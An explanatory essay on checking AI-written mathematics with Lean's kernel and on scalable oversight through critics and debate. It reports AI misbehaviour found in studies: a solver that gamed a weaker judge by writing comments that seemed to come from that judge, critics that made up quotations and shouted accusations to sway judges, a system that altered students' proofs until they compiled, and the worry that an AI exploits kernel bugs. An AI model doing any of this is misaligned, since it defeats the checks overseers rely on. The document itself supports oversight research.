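The website of Lean shows how to prove that factorials are always positive. (The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, and the factorial of 0 is 1.) With shorter names and each step on its own line, the code is:

```
def fact : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 1
  | k + 1 => (k + 1) * fact k

theorem fact_pos : ∀ n, 0 < fact n := by
  intro n
  induction n
  · grind [fact]
  · grind [fact]
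```

- The first three lines define a function, `fact`, on the natural numbers. Its value at 0 is 1, and its value at *k* + 1 is *k* + 1 times its value at *k*.
- The line beginning with `theorem` names the theorem and states it: for every natural number *n*, the factorial of *n* is greater than 0. The proof starts after `by`.
- `intro n` means "let *n* be any natural number".
- `induction n` splits the proof into two cases. The first is *n* = 0. The second is to show that if the theorem holds for some number, it also holds for the next one.
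- The first `grind` deals with 0, whose factorial is 1. The second deals with the next number, whose factorial is a product of two positive numbers.

`grind` is a program that searches for a proof on its own. Such programs are large and may contain mistakes, and the AI systems that now write much of the Lean code may also make mistakes. Users don't have to trust either, because Lean turns the result into a complete proof in a basic language, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof step by step.

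The basic language has a few rules. One is that a proof of "if A, then B" and a proof of A together make a proof of B, and the kernel checks that both proofs refer to the same A. The rule for induction requires a proof of both cases. If we changed `0 <` to `1 <` in the theorem, the first case would require 1 < 1, and a correct kernel would reject any attempt to prove it.

A proof can also use theorems that others have proved in Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes the main collection, Mathlib, which has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors.

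### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function ζ, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every complex number at which ζ is zero has a real part of ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's AI, Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it came with a four-page note but no paper.

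Reading one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. Even if only one line in ten million were wrong, independently of the others, a text of this length would have just an 18% chance of containing no error. But the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives four grounds:

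1. The formal statement is the one in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory have vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement. They compared it with a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib.
4. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof. The export is plain data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

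Checking the proof took far less time than reading it would. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on a large computer and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. It started from Alpöge's original archive and included a search of all 175,187 files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. Repeating the checks on other computers guards against a faulty machine or a mistake in running them, but not against a bug in a kernel that everybody uses.

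On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five theorems. These include the generalised hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions. Rubinstein reported the next day that six kernels had accepted this version.

None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers with AI's help. Its 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others stated in classical terms, but doesn't prove any of them outright.

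### The lines a person had to read

Only two of the 175,187 files contain the statements that the release claims to prove, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines of statements, or twenty-four with the list of axioms. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is:

For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

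The condition about negative even numbers is necessary because ζ is zero at all of them. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because mathematicians leave ζ undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who describe their work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), built Mathlib's ζ with a formula that involves 1/0 at this point. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, which gives ζ(1) a value of about −0.977.

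Loeffler's first formal statement did not exclude *s* = 1, and two other mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value at 1 had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value isn't 0, so excluding *s* = 1 turned out to make no difference.

A reader of these lines also relies on the definitions behind them, which can change. The short version of the proof uses a later version of Mathlib than the original, and Sutherland found that some lower-level definitions differ between the two Mathlib versions. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland has not formally checked that those definitions are equivalent.

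### Wrong statements, right proofs

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of a formal statement that looks right but isn't. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The formal statement in the post replaces the positive whole numbers with Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. It is therefore false, because *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a solution.

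A mistake like that would show up when somebody tried to prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares three formal versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is faithful. Another omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, so it is false and unprovable. The third is trivially true. This can happen if "there is a point whose value is at least as large as every other" becomes "for every point, there is a point whose value is at least as large", since each point can serve as its own example. A kernel would accept a proof of this version even though the proof wouldn't show that the function attains a maximum.

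A successful proof is therefore some evidence that the formal statement is right, but it is evidence only against mistakes that would make the statement false. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The author considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

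Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the theorem a reader cares about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proves the conjecture, but a reader who sees only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

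### Axioms and unfinished steps

Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof, and the file will still compile, with a warning. Authors can also declare new axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. For example, someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then cite that axiom as a one-line proof of the hypothesis.

Both are easy to detect, because a single command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and any use of `sorry` appears in the list. For the Riemann hypothesis, the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes equivalent statements equal. The second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets it treat related objects as equal, as when 13 o'clock and 1 o'clock count as the same position on a clock face.

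For *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the first author checked seven formal statements that an AI pipeline had produced against the originals. The pipeline had counted all seven as successes, but three did not match. One of those had a `sorry` in its central definition, and another covered only one direction of an equivalence.

### Bugs in the kernel

Everything so far assumes that the kernel works. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI, and Lean's kernel accepted it. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1.)

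De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of certain complicated definitions, so a proof could contain an invalid expression there undetected. Three days after Kumar's release, someone reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

The usual safeguard, checking the proof again with a kernel that other people wrote independently, failed in this case. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, did not have the same bug. But a week-old version of it had an unrelated one, and the disproof was built so that both kernels accepted it.

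The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson doubts that using an independent checker is worth the effort. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic, he says he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that OpenAI had helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. People found these mistakes by looking for bugs, so they don't quite refute Paulson, but they suggest that two kernels rarely fail in the same place by accident. An author who searches for weaknesses in both kernels can still find an invalid proof that both accept. Kernels that share a design can also share bugs. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

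A stronger safeguard is a kernel that comes with a proof of its own reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one such kernel, con-leche. Claude wrote it and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Con-leche could still go wrong if the compiler, the software that turns its code into a running program, has a bug. So Breitner used AI to make a second checker, con-ron, by translating con-leche into Rust, a language with a different compiler. The Lean and Mathlib communities used both for the Riemann hypothesis.

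Errors can also arise outside the kernel's logic. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a meaningless few-line proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked because of a bug in how Lean splits strings. Sutherland compiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the same version. This is a good reason to want checkers such as nanoda that don't run on Lean's own software.

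Some people worry that an AI system might exploit a bug in the proof checker's kernel instead of doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI system try this unless somebody had asked it to.

### Premises about the world

Suppose the bridge report says that the bridge has four spans of 65 metres and is therefore 260 metres long. We can state this in Lean as "if there are four spans, and each is 65 metres long, then their total length is 260 metres", and the kernel will accept a proof. But if the spans are really 60 metres long, the report is wrong even though the theorem is true, so somebody still has to measure the spans.

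This limit applies to every claim in the report about steel, inspections or repainting. A formal proof can still save work, because it shows which premises a conclusion needs. If a long calculation derives the safe load from 20 measurements, an engineer can check the measurements and let the kernel check the calculation.

But the premises must not contradict one another. If a report also gives the length of the same four spans as 240 metres, and an author includes all these figures as premises, Lean will accept a proof that the bridge can carry a million tonnes, because anything follows from a contradiction. The kernel won't report an error, and the list of axioms will look normal.

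### From prose to Lean

Until recently, few people had the time to write research mathematics in Lean. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that an AI system had produced in 11 days. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that this formal proof follows an account of Andrew Wiles's proof published in 1995. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify a paper.

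Translating the statement is a separate task, and compiling is a poor test of whether a translation is right. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks and used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the results. GPT-5.2 graded its own translations in the first two rows of the table below, and it was the only judge for the two newest models. People then reviewed the rejected translations from the GPT-5.2 agent, which could use Lean's error messages to correct its work, while models reviewed the rejected translations from the other systems.

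| System | Translations that compiled | Accepted by the judges | Compiled, but confirmed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.3% |

Error messages led the older model to produce many more correct translations, but also many more that compiled and were wrong. One of these wrong translations was the claim that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample. One of the two AI judges and one of the three human reviewers gave this translation full marks.

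The two newest models did far better, although the textbooks may have been in their training data. Their error rates are also minimums, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judges accepted. The review also missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues tested it against human verdicts. Even at an error rate of 1.3%, about four of every 300 statements would be wrong. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) fear that a rushed effort to translate everything would do lasting damage. For example, a wrong definition in a shared library changes the meaning of every later theorem that uses it.

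Translating a proof can also hide its errors, because the translator may correct them. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 with a proof that factorised it incorrectly, as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors and returned a valid proof. That proof establishes the theorem, even though the original argument is wrong.

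Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with the Lean code released alongside it. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. They argue that the Lean code establishes the main theorem without confirming every lemma in the paper, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though that doesn't rule out a program that translates most papers well.

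*LeanSide* (2026) measured how often such corrections happen in students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In twelve cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, that prevented the Lean version from compiling. Although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning, the system kept revising the Lean version until it compiled, which removed the error.

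Prose can also contain claims that the accompanying code doesn't prove. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond the theorems in the files. An overseer who wants to rely on a computer-checked paper therefore has to match each claim in the text to a formal statement and treat any claim without a match as unchecked.

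## Can a second model be relied on to point out the false claim?

When a proof assistant can't check a claim, such as the strength of the bridge's steel, a critic (a model whose task is to name a flaw) can save work for the judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. For example, if the critic points out that the report gives the steel's strength as 355 megapascals while the maker's certificate gives 235, the judge only has to look at the certificate.

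If a second model correctly objects to a claim, that proves the report contains a false claim, but if it finds nothing wrong, that is only weak evidence that every claim is true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the report contains one false claim, and the second model finds only 45% of false claims but never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, there is still a 35% chance that the report contains a false claim.

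### The first critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked reviewers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of stories and articles. Reviewers who also saw eight objections written by a model found about 50% more flaws. When a summary's writer had deliberately hidden a flaw in it, reviewers found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the reviewers' objections valid with help and 73% without, so the extra objections were about as good as the others.

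Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at recognising a flawed summary than at explaining the flaw, and they saw no clear sign that this gap shrank in larger models.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to critique computer code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then rated critiques of the altered programs, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT by rewarding critiques like those they rated highly. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience and spent 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

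CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones, so McAleese and colleagues added a setting that controls the length. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and contained fewer invented ones. Later systems also try to remove invented flaws automatically. DeepSeek, for example, trained a second checker to grade the first one's criticisms.

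### Debate as repeated criticism

A single objection from the second model is enough to expose a false claim if the judge can tell whether the objection is right. But if the second model objects that a report on a bridge uses the wrong formula for metal fatigue, and the model that wrote the report defends the formula, a judge who isn't an engineer can't tell which model is right.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting the two models keep arguing. In one version, a defender breaks the disputed claim down into smaller ones, and an attacker picks one that it thinks is false. They repeat this with the chosen claim until the dispute is about something the judge can decide. The argument over the fatigue formula might come down to whether the builders ground the welds smooth, which the judge could check in a photograph. One model wins and the other loses,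 so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

For example, suppose the defender claims there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. The defender has to say how many are in each half, and claims four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The judge checks that these add up to seven. The attacker disputes the three.
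2. The defender claims two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. The attacker disputes the two.
3. The defender claims one prime in 9 and 10, and one in 11 and 12. The attacker disputes the first.
4. The defender claims that 9 is prime and 10 is not. The attacker disputes the claim about 9. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and the attacker wins.

If the total is wrong, the count for at least one of the two halves must be wrong too, so the defender cannot avoid being caught by choosing a different lie. A defender who says six and counts correctly throughout cannot lose. The judge only has to do a few additions and test one number. Doubling the range adds one round, so a range of about a million numbers takes 20 rounds.

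Irving and colleagues also worked out which problems debate could settle in theory if the judge can do only quick calculations. Alone, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If one model supplies solutions, the judge can also handle puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Each added round of debate lets the judge settle harder questions, and with enough rounds it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But this result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, no matter how much computing that requires.

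### Flaws that neither debater can find

The attacker in the prime-counting example always knew which half was wrong. In other cases, an attacker may know that a conclusion is false, as engineers do after a failed load test, but not know which step of the argument is wrong. An argument is called obfuscated if neither debater can feasibly find its flaw.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) illustrates this problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest defender can still claim that it is prime. The defender divides the numbers that could be its smallest factor into two ranges and claims that neither range contains a factor. The attacker knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to find the factor to know which. After 20 such divisions, an attacker who guesses each time has about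 a one-in-a-million chance of having reached the range that contains the factor.

The judge can't simply side with an attacker who says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest attacker can say the same about a long, sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost every step that anyone checks is correct.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA example would fool a judge, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems. They could construct obfuscated arguments for all the problems they had been studying, and saw no way to tell these arguments from honest ones. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a plausible sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true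 if the answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the debater has a set of reasonable-sounding claims that together support the wrong answer, and neither debater knows which of them are false.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify only the kind of argument in which random checks would also find a flaw if there were one. The argument has to be short, or so robust that only many errors could overturn its conclusion. This would exclude much of what experts know. An engineer may rightly be 90% confident from long experience that a weld will crack, but be unable to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

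### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to make the defender write out the full argument before the debate, in steps small enough for the judge to assess. The attacker can then check every step and point to a false one, and the judge rules only on that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) develops this approach. It is "doubly efficient" because the judge makes a fixed number of decisions, however long the argument is, and an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with far more.

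The defender of RSA-2048 would lose under these rules. A proof by searching for factors would have to list the numbers tried, and there are far too many to write down.

The method assumes that honest defenders can write out their arguments in full, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this may be impossible. A calculation that is short for an AI system can become too long for even that system to write out if every step must be clear to a person. For a software project, the defender would have to document how and why every piece of code works. If the defender instead breaks the argument down only where the attacker asks, the documentation stays short, but obfuscated arguments become possible again.

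The attacker may not be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similarly efficient methods in which a single model has to convince the judge.

### Putting probabilities on sub-claims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the first model, the prover, divides its claim into sub-claims. The second model, the estimator, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and divides that one further. At the end, the judge decides whether a single small claim is true. The prover earns points for correctly saying whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low, and earns more when the errors are larger.

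Suppose a report has 256 claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither model can identify it. The prover marks all 256 as true and divides them into four blocks of 64. The estimator's answer is that exactly one block contains the false claim, so each block has a 75% chance of being free of errors. The prover picks a block, divides it into four blocks of 16, and repeats this until it reaches a single claim. The estimator's probability for the chosen part rises from 75% to 94%, 98.4% and 99.6%. The judge then examines the one remaining claim and will almost certainly find it true, but the prover gains almost nothing because the estimator had already given it a 99.6% chance of being true.

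The estimator gives the whole report no chance of being free of errors, which is consistent with its high confidence in each claim, as in the preface paradox. The prover also loses the points it would have received for agreeing with the estimator about the whole report at the start, so it would have scored higher by admitting the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can match, on average, any dishonest prover with comparable computing power. But the computing power the estimator needs grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims in each round. For *q* sub-claims, the bound contains a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, which is 64 for two sub-claims and more than a billion for ten. The prover therefore has to divide its argument into only a few parts at a time.

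For an honest prover to win, two more assumptions must hold. The prover has to be able to answer every sub-question correctly, and the argument has to be stable, which means that small errors in the sub-claims must not have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, an argument is stable with factor ρ if the following holds for every ε:

if each sub-claim's answer is changed with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε

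For example, suppose two-thirds of studies of a drug show it works, and the claim is that most do. The claim would be overturned only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong. This gives ρ = 4, so if each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being overturned, however many studies there are.

The claim that a report contains no false claim is much less stable, because any one of the report's claims can overturn it. If the prover divides the report into four parts in each round, ρ is 4 every time, and the product over the four rounds needed for 256 claims is 256. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal is roughly proportional to this product. Prover-estimator debate therefore has little advantage over checking the claims one by one if the question is whether *any* of them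 is false. It is better suited to conclusions supported by plenty of overlapping evidence. The stability condition is also equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily random checks can miss errors.

If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may lose the debate even though the argument's conclusion is true. That is the safer mistake for an overseer who wants to avoid accepting false claims, but it means the method may reject sound mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical sub-claims in Lean and using debate for the rest.

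An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three mathematicians found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors.

### Judges who make mistakes

Most of this theory assumes that the judge's final decision is correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead covers the case where a person questions one model and may make mistakes when checking its answers. Each further check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also makes the person more likely to reject a true claim by mistake.

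Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time, a true claim mistakenly fails each check 5% of the time, and a claim is rejected if it fails any check. If the results are independent, five checks let through 3% of false claims and 77% of true ones. Ten checks let through 0.1% of false claims, but only 60% of true ones. A tired judge also makes more mistakes per check, which makes long debates even worse. Dividing an argument into smaller points helps only if the points become easy enough to judge to make up for their larger number.

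### Training models to debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of early experiments on debate as mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were less clear when the judge had the same information. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points.

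In a study from August 2026, Kenton and colleagues examined whether a critic could prevent a related problem, reward hacking. AI companies increasingly train models with rewards from another model that acts as judge. Reward hacking occurs when the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving its work.

Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic, and the judge read its critique before deciding. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 points and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

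| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Right answers instead of a judge | 77.3% |

The gain of two points is small, although it closes 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with the right answers. More importantly, training with a critic kept accuracy close to its peak, whereas without one accuracy fell after its peak while the judge's rewards kept rising. In real use there are often no right answers to compare with, so nobody training without a critic would know when to stop.

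Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in its solutions that seemed to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues did not see these tricks in the debate version.

In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, and the judge soon sided with it on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but it also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, the critic learned to object almost every time. In one version, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it got more points for attacking them, and by the end of training the instruction made no difference.

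Such a critic is a serious problem when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited it to fewer than 50 words. Under these limits, the critic easily swayed the judge with invented quotations from the solution and accusations in capital letters. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts, although the solver also began to use capitals and accusations.

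The researchers then tried to train a critic to persuade the judge of the truth, rewarding it based on the right answers. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when it acted as the judge. A critic that can recognise an error may still fail to convince a judge that is weak or rarely changes its verdict.

Other attempts to prevent reward hacking did worse. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster hacking, and numbering the steps of a solution lowered its accuracy. Debate did no better than the ordinary version when the critic was a separate model that did not learn along with the solver.

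The judge also only had to decide whether the final answer was right. A solution could contain a false step and still count as correct, so the study doesn't show whether debate would expose every false claim in a longer text.

### When a critic improves the judge's verdicts

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without any training. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its solution without an opponent. In the debate condition, another copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution.

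The table shows how much debate improved the judge's verdicts, on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge worked something out for itself, in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
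| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the last two. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge got simpler instructions, mostly because the judge then did better without a critic. In all three pairings where debate helped, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as it did without the critic.

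According to Elasky and colleagues, two conditions separate the successful pairings from the failures. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection instead of summarising it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two. Five pairings are too few to show whether one condition would be enough, or whether the successful models were simply more capable.

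*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a program that had to build a tree, which is a network of points without loops. The tree had to have *n* points and branch sizes that add up to a given number *s*. The program rejected *s* only if it was smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge went through the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and showed that the program fails when *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which it should reject because the minimum is 5. The judge confirmed this and rejected the program.

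In a case from one of the failed pairings, a program gave the wrong answer for *n* = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge included *n* = 0 in a table of checks, but wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for that case and dismissed the objection with high confidence. Running the program once with *n* = 0 would have shown that the critic was right.

Further rounds of debate added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it saw the whole debate or only the critic's first statement. For tasks like these, an overseer can save money by asking for one independent criticism. These judges could see the whole solution and test a specific objection to it. The theory of debate is about arguments too large for the judge to assess, so this result doesn't contradict it.

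Unlike the critic in the Gemini experiment, the critics in this study mostly accepted wrong solutions and seldom invented flaws. They had not been trained to win debates, which may explain the difference. An overseer should therefore measure both misses and false alarms, and measure them again if the critic is later trained to persuade a judge. Elasky and colleagues recommend first testing a critic and judge on a small set of cases with known answers, and reading some of the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the objections.

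### People and models as judges

People may benefit from debate more reliably than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had 507 people each choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical subject, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose once before and once after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. About half began with a false belief about the subject.

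After reading a debate between two copies of the model, 57.6% of participants chose the true statement, up from 41.3% before. In a comparison group, participants could question a single copy that argued for one statement, which was false in half of the cases. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate clearly helped, but more than four in ten participants still chose the false statement.

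Combining several people's verdicts helped somewhat more. When Carro and colleagues counted majority votes within small groups, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting the groups discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Judgments were also right more often when people were very confident after a debate. Those made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they were only 28% of all judgments.

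The results for AI judges varied by model. When the researchers did not tell the models to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

In panels of identical models, outnumbered judges were also more likely to give up correct answers than wrong ones. Carro and colleagues instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true belief and others from a false one, and had them discuss each debate in groups of three. Outnumbered copies gave up correct answers 26% of the time and wrong answers 18% of the time. In larger panels of different models, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up wrong answers than correct ones, and discussion raised accuracy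 from 58% to 64%.

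## When can a few checks vouch for a whole report?

An overseer who wants a 95% chance of finding a single false claim among 300 has to check 285 of them. Far fewer checks can be enough if the overseer only wants to know whether a conclusion is true, and if one or two errors could not make it false. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, worked out how the number of checks needed depends on the way a conclusion rests on its evidence.

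### How many errors it takes to overturn a conclusion

Suppose the bridge report claims that a certain paint protects steel, and everyone agrees to accept this if most of the 99 published studies of the paint are sound and support it. The report counts 66 such studies. If the claim fails this test, at most 49 studies qualify, so at least 17 of the 66 were wrongly counted. An overseer who checks one of the 66 at random then has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a wrongly counted study. When a report counts two-thirds of the studies as support, this chance is at least 25%, however many studies there are.

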